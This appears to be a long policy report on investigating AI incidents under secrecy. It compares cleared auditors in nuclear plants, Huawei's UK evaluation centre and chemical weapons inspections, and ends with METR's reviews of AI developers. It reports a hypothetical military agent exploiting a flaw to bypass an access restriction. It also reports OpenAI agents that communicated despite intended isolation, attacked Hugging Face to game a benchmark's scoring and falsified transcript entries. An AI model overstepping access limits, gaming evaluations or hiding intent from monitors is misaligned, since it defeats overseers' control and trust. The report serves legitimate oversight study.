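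Gillibrand's bill also requires logs detailed enough for an investigation, but only for uses that the secretary designates as "high-consequence". The bill's definition of that term mentions "mission-critical logistics and sustainment", so the spare-parts agent might qualify. Whether the agent kept a log could therefore depend on how an official had labeled a supply task months earlier.

The second bill, from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, focuses on suppliers with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would report security incidents such as stolen model weights within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying model behavior within seven days, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete. This is useful because a false certificate is easier to punish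 than a failure to report. But suppliers can report only what they see, and in the test case the command holds the log.

### Deeks's double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes how government secrecy adds a second black box around AI. The inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even its users may be unable to explain, and the outer box is the secrecy around national security agencies' use of it.

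Her argument starts from how democracies supervise secret programs. Voters cannot see these programs, so they depend on congressional committees, courts, inspectors general and the government's own lawyers to ask whether they are lawful and competent. These overseers expect officials to justify their decisions, but they already have little time and few technical staff. AI makes their work harder because the official they question may not know why the system did what it did. In the test case, a senator with every clearance could read the whole log and still not learn whether the model's training had caused the agent to break in.

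Deeks proposes, among other remedies, that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, requiring approval at the highest level and notice to Congress.

Software can be easier to examine than people. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that, with the right records, investigators can test an algorithm's decisions in ways they can't test a human's, such as by changing one input and running it again. This applies partly to AI agents. METR's investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had written to one another before the Hugging Face break-in, a kind of record human intruders rarely leave. But an agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of its behavior, and a rerun requires the same model version, instructions and data, all of which may be secret or gone.

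Another reply is that the military has its own reasons to want reliable AI, because unreliable systems lose battles and kill the people who use them. Nguyen's description of in-house testing fits this view. Sagan's near misses are a reason not to rely too heavily on this incentive, since nuclear commanders also had strong reasons to want safe weapons and still failed to pass on warnings.

Deeks's covert action model would bring the gravest uses of AI to Congress's attention, but control incidents can also occur in routine uses. It could miss an incident in a system that summarizes spare parts, for example, because that use would not require the president's approval.

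### Secret tests for commercial models

The secrecy around government AI now extends to models that the public uses. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how capable AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

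Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. They presented it to leading developers on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Much of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. The framework appeared to leave out models with downloadable weights, though The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports that officials were thinking of adding them.

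Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that it protects national security and that the document will keep changing. The first reason has some merit for the tests themselves. A published hacking benchmark could show adversaries what the government fears most, and developers could train their models to get the scores they wanted. The second reason is weaker, since agencies routinely publish drafts and revise them.

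Critics held differing political views. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, feared a de facto licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge so that the public could question it. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from large rivals.

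Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the most useful distinction, telling The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". A Semafor columnist offered a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, that the government had not yet worked out much worth hiding. If so, there would be less reason to suspect its motives, but its ability to review models would still be in doubt.

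For incident reporting, the rules of the program matter more than the test questions. If a covered model later breaks into a hospital's computer systems, investigators will want to know whether the government tested it for that behavior, what it found and whom it told. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to revisit an assessment after an incident. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders do not know whether they could distinguish a failed review from one that never took place.

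The government's other testing program is slightly more open. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that these allow tests before and after a model's release. TRAINS, a group that includes staff from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, tests mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration did not disclose details of the agreements or say what it would do about bad results.

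CAISI could still be valuable after a classified incident, because few other groups have both access to the models and colleagues from the defense agencies. Its agreements already provide for testing models after release. They would also have to let it examine a particular failure at a command's request and share its findings with the model's other users.

### The test case before two boards

The first obstacle to using the two-report system is that nothing in the test case would trigger it. The military sorts accidents mainly by deaths, injuries and the cost of damage, and the agent caused none of these. The department would need a new trigger, such as any control incident in which an agent bypassed an access restriction.

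If it had one, the command's superiors, rather than the command itself, would appoint a safety board with a cleared specialist from CAISI or the NSA. A staff member might admit to the board that she saw an early alert and dismissed it. One of the developer's engineers might admit that training had rewarded finishing tasks above all else. Neither would be likely to say so to someone preparing a lawsuit. The Air Force already extends its promise of confidentiality to manufacturers' employees, so covering AI developers' employees would not require much change.

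Under the logic of *Machin*, the agent's log resembles the wreckage and should go to the second board as fact, together with any reruns of the model. Unlike wreckage, the log contains sentences that look like testimony, in which the model explains what it is about to do. But privilege exists to encourage frightened people to talk, and the model wrote its reasoning without any promise of confidentiality. The engineer's account of the training decisions stays privileged.

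| Evidence | Safety board | Accident board | Published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | Yes | Yes | A description, without maintenance records |
| Staff member's admission about the alert | Yes, privileged | Only if she repeats it | Only if she repeats it |
| Engineer's account of training | Yes, privileged | Only from another source | Perhaps, if the developer agrees |
| Six-hour delay before the alarm | Yes | Yes | Only if the command does not classify it |
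| Details of the software flaw | Yes | Yes | After a repair |

The published report could therefore name the flawed file-management program as the cause, even though the separate safety board knew about the training. In aviation this does limited harm, because the service that flies the aircraft reads the privileged report and can ground the fleet. A commercial AI model is deployed much more widely. Civilian agencies, banks and hospitals also run it, and they have no right to the privileged findings.

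The developer could pass the lesson on to its other customers, much as an aircraft manufacturer warns all its customers after a military crash reveals a defect. The safety board would first have to give the developer an unclassified statement of the problem, saying that the agent lacked data, met an access restriction, and exploited a flaw to get past it. The developer would then decide how much to tell its other customers, and it has commercial reasons to say little. Withholding the details would be harder if CAISI also received the statement. The flaw itself could be reported to the clearinghouse that the June order set up under the Treasury to validate software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, unless the government wanted to keep it for intelligence work.

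The boards would also need something like SUBSAFE's evidence before the command switched the agent back on. Investigators could build an unclassified copy of the task with invented parts records, leave out the same kinds of figures, and run the repaired agent many times. If it still broke the restriction in 5% of attempts, the chance of no violations in 60 independent runs would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty clean runs would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen below 5%, if the agent behaves in the copy as it does on the real network. Because the records are invented, the boards could publish the test and the result. Another agency running the same model could repeat the test on its own copy.

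## Cleared auditors in nuclear, telecom and arms control inspection

If the military investigated the test case as it does a plane crash, both boards would answer to the department that ran the agent. A cleared auditor comes from outside. Such an auditor

- may see the secret evidence;
- does not answer to the operator;
- chooses what to examine; and
- may publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

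Several other kinds of examiner have some of these properties.

| Examiner | Sees the secret evidence | Independent of the operator | Chooses what to examine | May publish a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inspector | Yes | No | Usually, unless a superior objects | Seldom |
| Paid consultant | Only what the client shows | No, the client can end the contract | Within limits the client sets | Only if the client agrees |
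| Government customer | Often | Only if someone else runs the system | As far as the contract allows | Yes, but it may prefer not to |
| Cleared auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A government customer is not an auditor, though people can easily mistake it for one because it has clearances and does not work for the developer. In the test case, the customer is the command whose own controls failed. Even a customer that only bought a faulty product may not want to admit that it chose badly.

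US nuclear weapons plants, British phone networks and the chemical weapons treaty have each had something close to a cleared auditor.

### The safety board for nuclear weapons plants

During the Cold War, the US government kept outsiders from overseeing its nuclear weapons plants so it could produce as many weapons as possible. Workers and nearby residents suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to provide independent oversight. The Energy Department still owns the plants and regulates their safety itself.

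The president appoints up to five experts to the Board, which can employ up to 130 staff. The U.S. Code lets the Board station inspectors at the plants, subpoena witnesses and documents, and require the energy secretary to report information to it, including classified information. Congress sets the Board's budget in annual spending bills, so the Energy Department cannot cut it. But the energy secretary, who is responsible for the plants, grants the clearances that the Board's staff need to inspect them.

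The Board cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Its main power is to make the secretary respond publicly to its recommendations. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the section that follows it set out the process:

1. The Board sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It then issues the final recommendation and publishes it.
3. The secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 if the Board agrees, to accept or reject it and publish a response.
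4. If the secretary rejects it, the Board reaffirms or revises it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. If the secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan, with a possible extension of 45 days, and a year to carry it out. If the work takes longer, the secretary must explain the delay to Congress.

The published documents leave out classified information. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, the president, rather than the secretary, decides what to do.

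This process has led to repairs. In 2009 the Board warned that an earthquake at the Los Alamos plutonium building could start a fire and expose the public to far more radiation than the department's guideline allowed. The department accepted the Board's recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened parts of the building. The process has also failed at times. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium, a radioactive gas, at its Savannah River plant in South Carolina. The Board then required yearly reports on safety improvements there, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

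### Who decides what the Board may see

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which told its staff how to deal with the Board. The order replaced a manual whose first version the two agencies had developed together in 1996. The deputy secretary argued that the manual had blurred the distinction between the department's role as owner and regulator of the plants and the Board's role as an outside adviser. The Board objected that the order limited its access to information and exempted workers at the sites from its oversight.

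GAO, Congress's audit office, largely sided with the Board. Its *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order restricted access in ways the law did not and conflicted with a long-standing practice of letting the Board's staff attend certain meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons.

By then Congress had already changed the law. Since December 2019 the secretary has had to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary, and may refuse only a person who lacks a clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Both agencies must report to Congress twice a year on written requests that the secretary denied. The department replaced the order in June 2020. GAO reported that the Board still feared a broad reading of the remaining grounds for refusal. It recommended a written agreement, which the two agencies signed in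 2022.

In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no denials of access for the previous six months. A year later the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight and described its problems with access as "the most significant in its history". The denials covered safety meetings, schedules of hazardous experiments, and the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex. At the Department of Energy's Nevada site, officials resumed sending some of the reports they had withheld, but blacked out anything they considered outside the Board's authority.

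Several of the denials followed a memorandum that two senior department officials sent to field offices on 10 March 2026. It barred the offices from giving the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board drafts of safety rules or internal deliberations, and told them to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority. The officials argued that the Board only advises, that its authority excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, and that the department must protect executive privilege and security. These points have some basis in law. But in its reply of 29 April, the Board pointed out that the same law entitles it to any weapons information it needs for its work and forbids it to publish deliberative material, a ban that would make no sense if the Board could never receive such material.

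The Board and the department mainly disagree about who decides whether a document is relevant. The Board had asked for 33 documents about the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be dangerous. On 11 March the department paused its help while it considered whether the review was within the Board's authority. In July the Board still could not carry out the review.

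The Board has also lacked its quorum of three members since January 2025, when its chair retired. Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 2025, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The departing acting chair delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports. But The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year without a quorum the agency could essentially offer only nonbinding advice. Some department officials have cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering requests, although the Board maintains that the duty to cooperate does not depend on it. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the White House had still not nominated enough members.

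During this time, the department was also raising weapons production and rewriting its safety rules. In August 2026 it revised 46 directives and cancelled four. Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) have asked the department's inspector general to investigate, partly because they believe the changes eliminate standardized reporting of incidents and injuries.

### Huawei's code under British eyes

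In 2005, BT, Britain's largest phone company, chose the Chinese company Huawei as a supplier for its network. British officials worried about hidden access for the Chinese state and about ordinary flaws that anyone could exploit. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire in 2010.

Huawei pays for the centre and indirectly owns it, but the British government vets its staff to a level that allows access to top secret material. The staff test Huawei's equipment, read its source code, and report flaws to Huawei and the phone companies that use its products.

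In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, chaired by a senior intelligence official, with members from government, the phone companies and Huawei. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also began a yearly audit of whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* accepted Ernst & Young's finding that the centre's controls supported its independence, and concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its 2017–18 report, however, the board could offer "only limited assurance" that this was still so. It stressed that the centre had done its job and that the problems had come to light because the system was working.

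The centre could not routinely show that the source code it read matched the software running in British networks. Software makers turn source code into a machine-readable file, called a binary, before they install it. An examiner can build the binary from the source code and compare it with the installed one, but this works only if the same code always produces the same binary. IT Pro's *UK gov: Huawei hardware could pose national security risk* quotes the government's aim of having such repeatable builds for every Huawei product in Britain. Until Huawei could supply them, the centre risked reviewing code that was not in use.

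The public reports gave enough detail for engineers to judge the quality of Huawei's work without showing attackers where to strike. In 2019, for example, the oversight board reported that one product had contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so a security fix might have to go into dozens of places. As Li and Soo noted in the *South China Morning Post*, the report did not attribute the flaws to interference by the Chinese state, which would have called for different remedies than bad engineering.

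Publishing the findings did not quickly improve Huawei's software. The 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance", and the oversight board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei would complete its promised reforms, according to Converge Digest. In July 2020 the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove it by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was US sanctions, which would force Huawei to use different chips that British officials did not think they could vouch for. The centre's findings probably made the decision easier, but ministers had known about them in January, when they decided to let Huawei keep a limited role.

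### Covering the equipment and answering the question

Chemical weapons inspectors sometimes have to check a site without learning its secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the members fund jointly, sends the inspectors. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

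Early in the negotiations the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". British trials at sensitive sites helped to persuade governments to accept managed access instead, which gives the host state several ways to protect its secrets. It may

- remove sensitive papers and log off computers;
- cover displays and equipment;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the treaty;
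- let inspectors pick only a certain number of buildings to enter; and
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a room.

A host that uses these measures must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from a doorway. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so other states can judge a refusal without knowing what was hidden.

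The restriction on samples can be built into the equipment. Inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that compares a sample with a library of treaty-relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so a company's secret product never appears on the screen.

Challenge inspections have little track record. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, although several publicly accused others of violations. Routine OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023, but they were visiting sites that governments had volunteered. The nearest real test of inspecting covered equipment came in 2004, when Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende uranium plant behind panels to protect their design. After months of argument, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted a better view of the surrounding pipes and valves. This let them check that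 the uranium going into the centrifuges matched the uranium coming out, without seeing the centrifuges.

Managed access could help with parts of the test case. The command could replace part names and quantities in the agent's log with neutral labels and leave the order of the agent's actions visible. A specialist without a clearance might then be able to confirm that the agent encountered a restriction, looked for a flaw and used it. If the specialist asked about a hidden entry, the command would have to show in some other way that the entry did not matter.

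It would help much less in explaining why the agent did this. Chemical inspectors usually know what they are looking for, but investigators of an AI agent may not know which evidence matters until they see it.

| | Nuclear safety board | Huawei centre | Chemical inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Congress | Huawei | Member states |
| Who clears the examiners | The energy secretary | The British government | Nobody, but states can reject inspectors in advance |
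| Who settles access disputes | Congress, by changing the law | The oversight board | The host on site; the executive council judges afterwards |
| What reached the public | Recommendations, replies and lists of denials | A yearly report with a graded conclusion | Mostly totals; detailed results go to states |
| What changed | Some repairs; a stronger access law | Flaws fixed one by one; little reform of Huawei's methods | Declared stockpiles destroyed; challenge inspections unused |

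### Can a trusted examiner replace open evidence?

The case for cleared auditors is that most people already rely on experts to read evidence for them. Few phone customers could have understood Huawei's source code if it had been public. An examiner who sees everything relevant, understands it and reports honestly can therefore give the public most of what open evidence would, but only if the public believes the examiner has done all three.

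An examiner who depends on the operator may go easy on it. Suppose that half of operators' reports are sound, and that a dependent examiner approves every sound report and 80% of the unsound ones. Of 100 reports, the examiner approves 50 sound ones and 40 unsound ones, so approval raises the chance that a report is sound only from 50% to 56%. If an independent examiner also approves every sound report but only 10% of the unsound ones, approval raises the chance to 91%. In this example, a rejection from either examiner means the report is unsound, because neither rejects sound reports.

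The Huawei centre was at risk of capture because its staff worked for the company whose products they examined. Their findings still led the oversight board to publish embarrassing verdicts year after year, and in 2020 Ernst & Young again found no major concern about their independence, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. Vendor-funded inspection can therefore work if someone else vets the staff and decides what to publish. The reassuring early reports deserve less weight than the critical later ones. Huawei's engineering was probably no better in 2015 than in 2018, and the government had a reason to be reassuring because it had allowed the equipment into the network.

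Independence from the operator does not guarantee good work either. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) cites earlier assessments that the Board had become less effective, largely because its members got along badly.

Dependence on the operator for access is harder to overcome. The Board has better legal rights than any AI examiner, including subpoenas and a statute that Congress strengthened to stop the department from limiting its access. It still lost access within months once the department reinterpreted the law and the president left seats empty. With one member, the Board would struggle to fight a cabinet department in court. But it must report denials to Congress, so reporters and senators could still see what it had not been allowed to check. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, was still following the Nevada dispute in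 late November.

An operator can also comply with every request and still mislead an examiner by choosing the evidence. Suppose an agent's log has 100 segments and five of them reveal the real cause of an incident. If the command picks ten segments to hand over, it can leave out all five. If the examiner picks ten at random, the chance of getting at least one of the five is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 42%

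The examiner would have to open 37 segments to raise the chance to 90%. Random selection works well for finding widespread problems, such as poor code throughout a product, but to find a single decisive entry, the examiner needs the whole log.

Delay is another danger because it gives a host time to remove evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can keep inspectors out of a challenged site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site during that time, and chemicals tend to leave traces. But someone could delete an AI system's logs in seconds, so auditors need the logs preserved before any argument about access begins.

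Finally, outsiders cannot repeat an examination of secret evidence, so an honest mistake may go unnoticed unless a second cleared team repeats the work. When the OPCW sends samples for analysis, at least two approved laboratories must test them. An AI auditor could likewise have two teams read the same log separately and compare their explanations before either talks to the operator. Two teams with the same training might still make the same mistake, and it may be hard to find two teams with both clearances and knowledge of frontier models.

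To repeat the work, the auditor also needs the exact system that ran. Huawei's builds show how hard it can be to confirm that a system is the same one, even when a company hands over its source code. If the auditor reruns the spare-parts task on a newer version of the model and the agent behaves well, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the auditor may only have tested a different system.

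A trusted examiner can therefore replace open evidence for some purposes and for a limited time. The public could rely on the Huawei reports because the arrangement lasted for years, produced both favorable and unfavorable findings, and had its independence checked by someone else. A single favorable finding from a new AI auditor would deserve much less trust.

### What an examiner of the test case would lack

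In the test case, the closest thing to a cleared auditor is the Defense Department's inspector general, to whom the developer's engineer could take her complaint. That office chooses most of its own subjects and publishes many of its reports. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, knows more about frontier models but cannot make a military command share its files. Outside investigators such as METR know how to read an agent's logs but have no right to see classified ones.

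The three models suggest eight conditions for a cleared auditor. The inspector general would meet some of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | In the test case today |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right to the evidence | The Energy Department used doubts about the Board's authority to stop a review | Largely met, but the defense secretary can block some inquiries on national security grounds, with notice to Congress |
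| Clearances from someone other than the operator | The energy secretary clears the Board's staff | Not met; the Defense Department decides who gets access |
| Secure money and filled posts | The Board has one member out of five | Partly met; Congress provides the money, but the president can dismiss the inspector general |
| Free choice of what to examine | An operator can hand over only harmless evidence | Mostly met |
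| Preserved logs and the exact system that ran | The Huawei centre could not routinely match source code to installed software | No binding rule clearly requires the command to keep the exact model version |
| Enough technical skill | A person with every clearance may still misread a log | Doubtful without help from CAISI or the NSA |
| A right to publish conclusions and refusals | Denial reports revealed what the Board could not check | Partly met; the department decides what is classified |
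| A duty on someone to respond | The energy secretary has to answer recommendations publicly | Partly met for the command; the developer has no general duty to answer publicly |

The lack of technical skill may be the easiest problem to fix. The law already lets the nuclear safety board use employees of other agencies if those agencies agree, and the inspector general could similarly ask CAISI for specialists. The specialists would need clearances in advance, because vetting can take months and the command will want to restart its agent within days.

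Independence is harder to secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. Congress could give an AI auditor's members fixed terms and let them serve until their successors arrive, but in 2019 it stopped most members of the nuclear safety board from staying on after their terms ended. An auditor that belonged to Congress, as GAO does, would depend less on the president but would still need the Defense Department's cooperation to work on a classified network.

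The auditor would also need access to the developer, which holds the training records. An auditor confined to the command's network might never meet the engineers who understand those records, because they may work in a different building from the cleared staff who maintain the model.

A short conclusion from the auditor could still be useful. The auditor might give high assurance that the agent broke into the second set of records, but only limited assurance that the patch will prevent a repeat, having been unable to rule out a cause in the model's training. Those two grades would reveal nothing about aircraft parts or the developer's methods, but they would give a civilian agency running the same model a reason to restrict its own agent until it heard more from the developer.

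## Outside investigators inside AI companies

Trade secrets are easier to show an outsider than classified records, because the outsider only has to sign a confidentiality agreement. METR has published detailed accounts of what outsiders see under such agreements, what they may make public and what the companies remove. It began by reviewing a developer's arguments that its models were safe, and in August 2026 it investigated the Hugging Face break-in under similar terms.

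### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and it asked METR to check the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report, the version it planned to publish, a critique by an internal team, and samples of data from its tests.

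METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. In one answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model may stop writing down bad intentions that it still has. When METR asked for details, Anthropic apparently looked closely for the first time. It found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

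METR wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions in public, on four points:

- what kind of material they covered;
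- whether the stated reasons for them were sound;
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any of them affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

METR found the redactions small and justified on balance. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and the public version showed where each one was. The only redactions that affected METR's assessment concerned the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4, and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers.

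Any company can claim that the passages it redacts are harmless trade secrets. An outside investigator who has read them can publish a redaction statement, which confirms or denies that claim without revealing the passages. The investigator has the same role as a trusted official who certifies that the reasons for secrecy are genuine.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing. A draft of METR's review listed six significant objections and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed three significant objections and nine minor ones.

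METR's later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again accepted the conclusion but suspected that the model had recognized some of Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make the results less reliable. It also knew of mild misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

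In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests. For both 2026 reports, METR published separate reviews of the text it first received and the revised text, so readers can see what Anthropic changed.

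The May review also showed that redaction statements can miss information a company never included in its report. Anthropic had not asked for comments on any redactions, but its argument relied heavily on internal data that it had left out of the report. METR did not assess whether leaving out the data was appropriate. A company can therefore avoid visible redactions by writing a less detailed report, unless the reviewer also comments on what was omitted.

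### Six days at OpenAI

The August investigation used the same kind of access to study an actual incident. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

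OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior, such as what instructions they had received, how they had reasoned, and whether they had cooperated or concealed what they did. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, which was whether the hacking benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement put these subjects out of bounds:

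- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- how the behavior had arisen in training, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the breach had spread;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could cheat convincingly. The outside investigators thus corrected earlier accounts, which had said the agents were trying to steal the answers.

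They also dealt well with a problem for any examiner who depends on the operator for evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss anything the searcher doesn't already suspect. On the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board.

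The investigators then drew 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity. If 5% of the messages had come from agents missing from the dataset, the chance of drawing none of those messages would have been 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Other weaknesses were harder to fix. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol tended to adopt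 the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR states on the front page of its report that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The noted redactions included some numbers and some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. METR paraphrased some of the others.

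### Who controlled the terms

Some readers objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The criticism is largely fair on scope. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page report covered the weeks before and after the attack, while the outside investigators concentrated on the attack itself. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. As a result, only OpenAI has explained its decision to continue testing after the escapes in late May, and that decision matters more for accountability than anything the agents wrote to one another.

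To its credit, OpenAI gave the investigators more time and data than it had first offered. It also agreed at the outset that they could publish the general scope and terms of their work, so readers can see what the investigators did not examine.

Besides removing nonpublic information, OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR had made no changes of tone in response to Anthropic's prepublication review in 2025. In a footnote to the August report, METR explains that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive claims.

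Few auditors would admit this, but readers can't easily use the admission because they can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter. METR does face a real dilemma. Suppose investigators expect ten serious incidents over the next few years, and one harsh paragraph would lower their chance of being invited to investigate each from 80% to 60%. On average, they would lose two investigations. Leaving the paragraph out might serve the public better in the long run, but it would make the current report less informative. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have to make that choice.

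The companies have less influence through money. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier companies' employees. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it examines, and its research would be harder without it.

### When most of the evidence is blacked out

METR's next large project tested how useful a redaction statement is when the company redacts nearly everything important. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team worked the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs inside Anthropic, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, and took no payment.

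They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. One basis for the estimate was an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| How METR calculated the speedup | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
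| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

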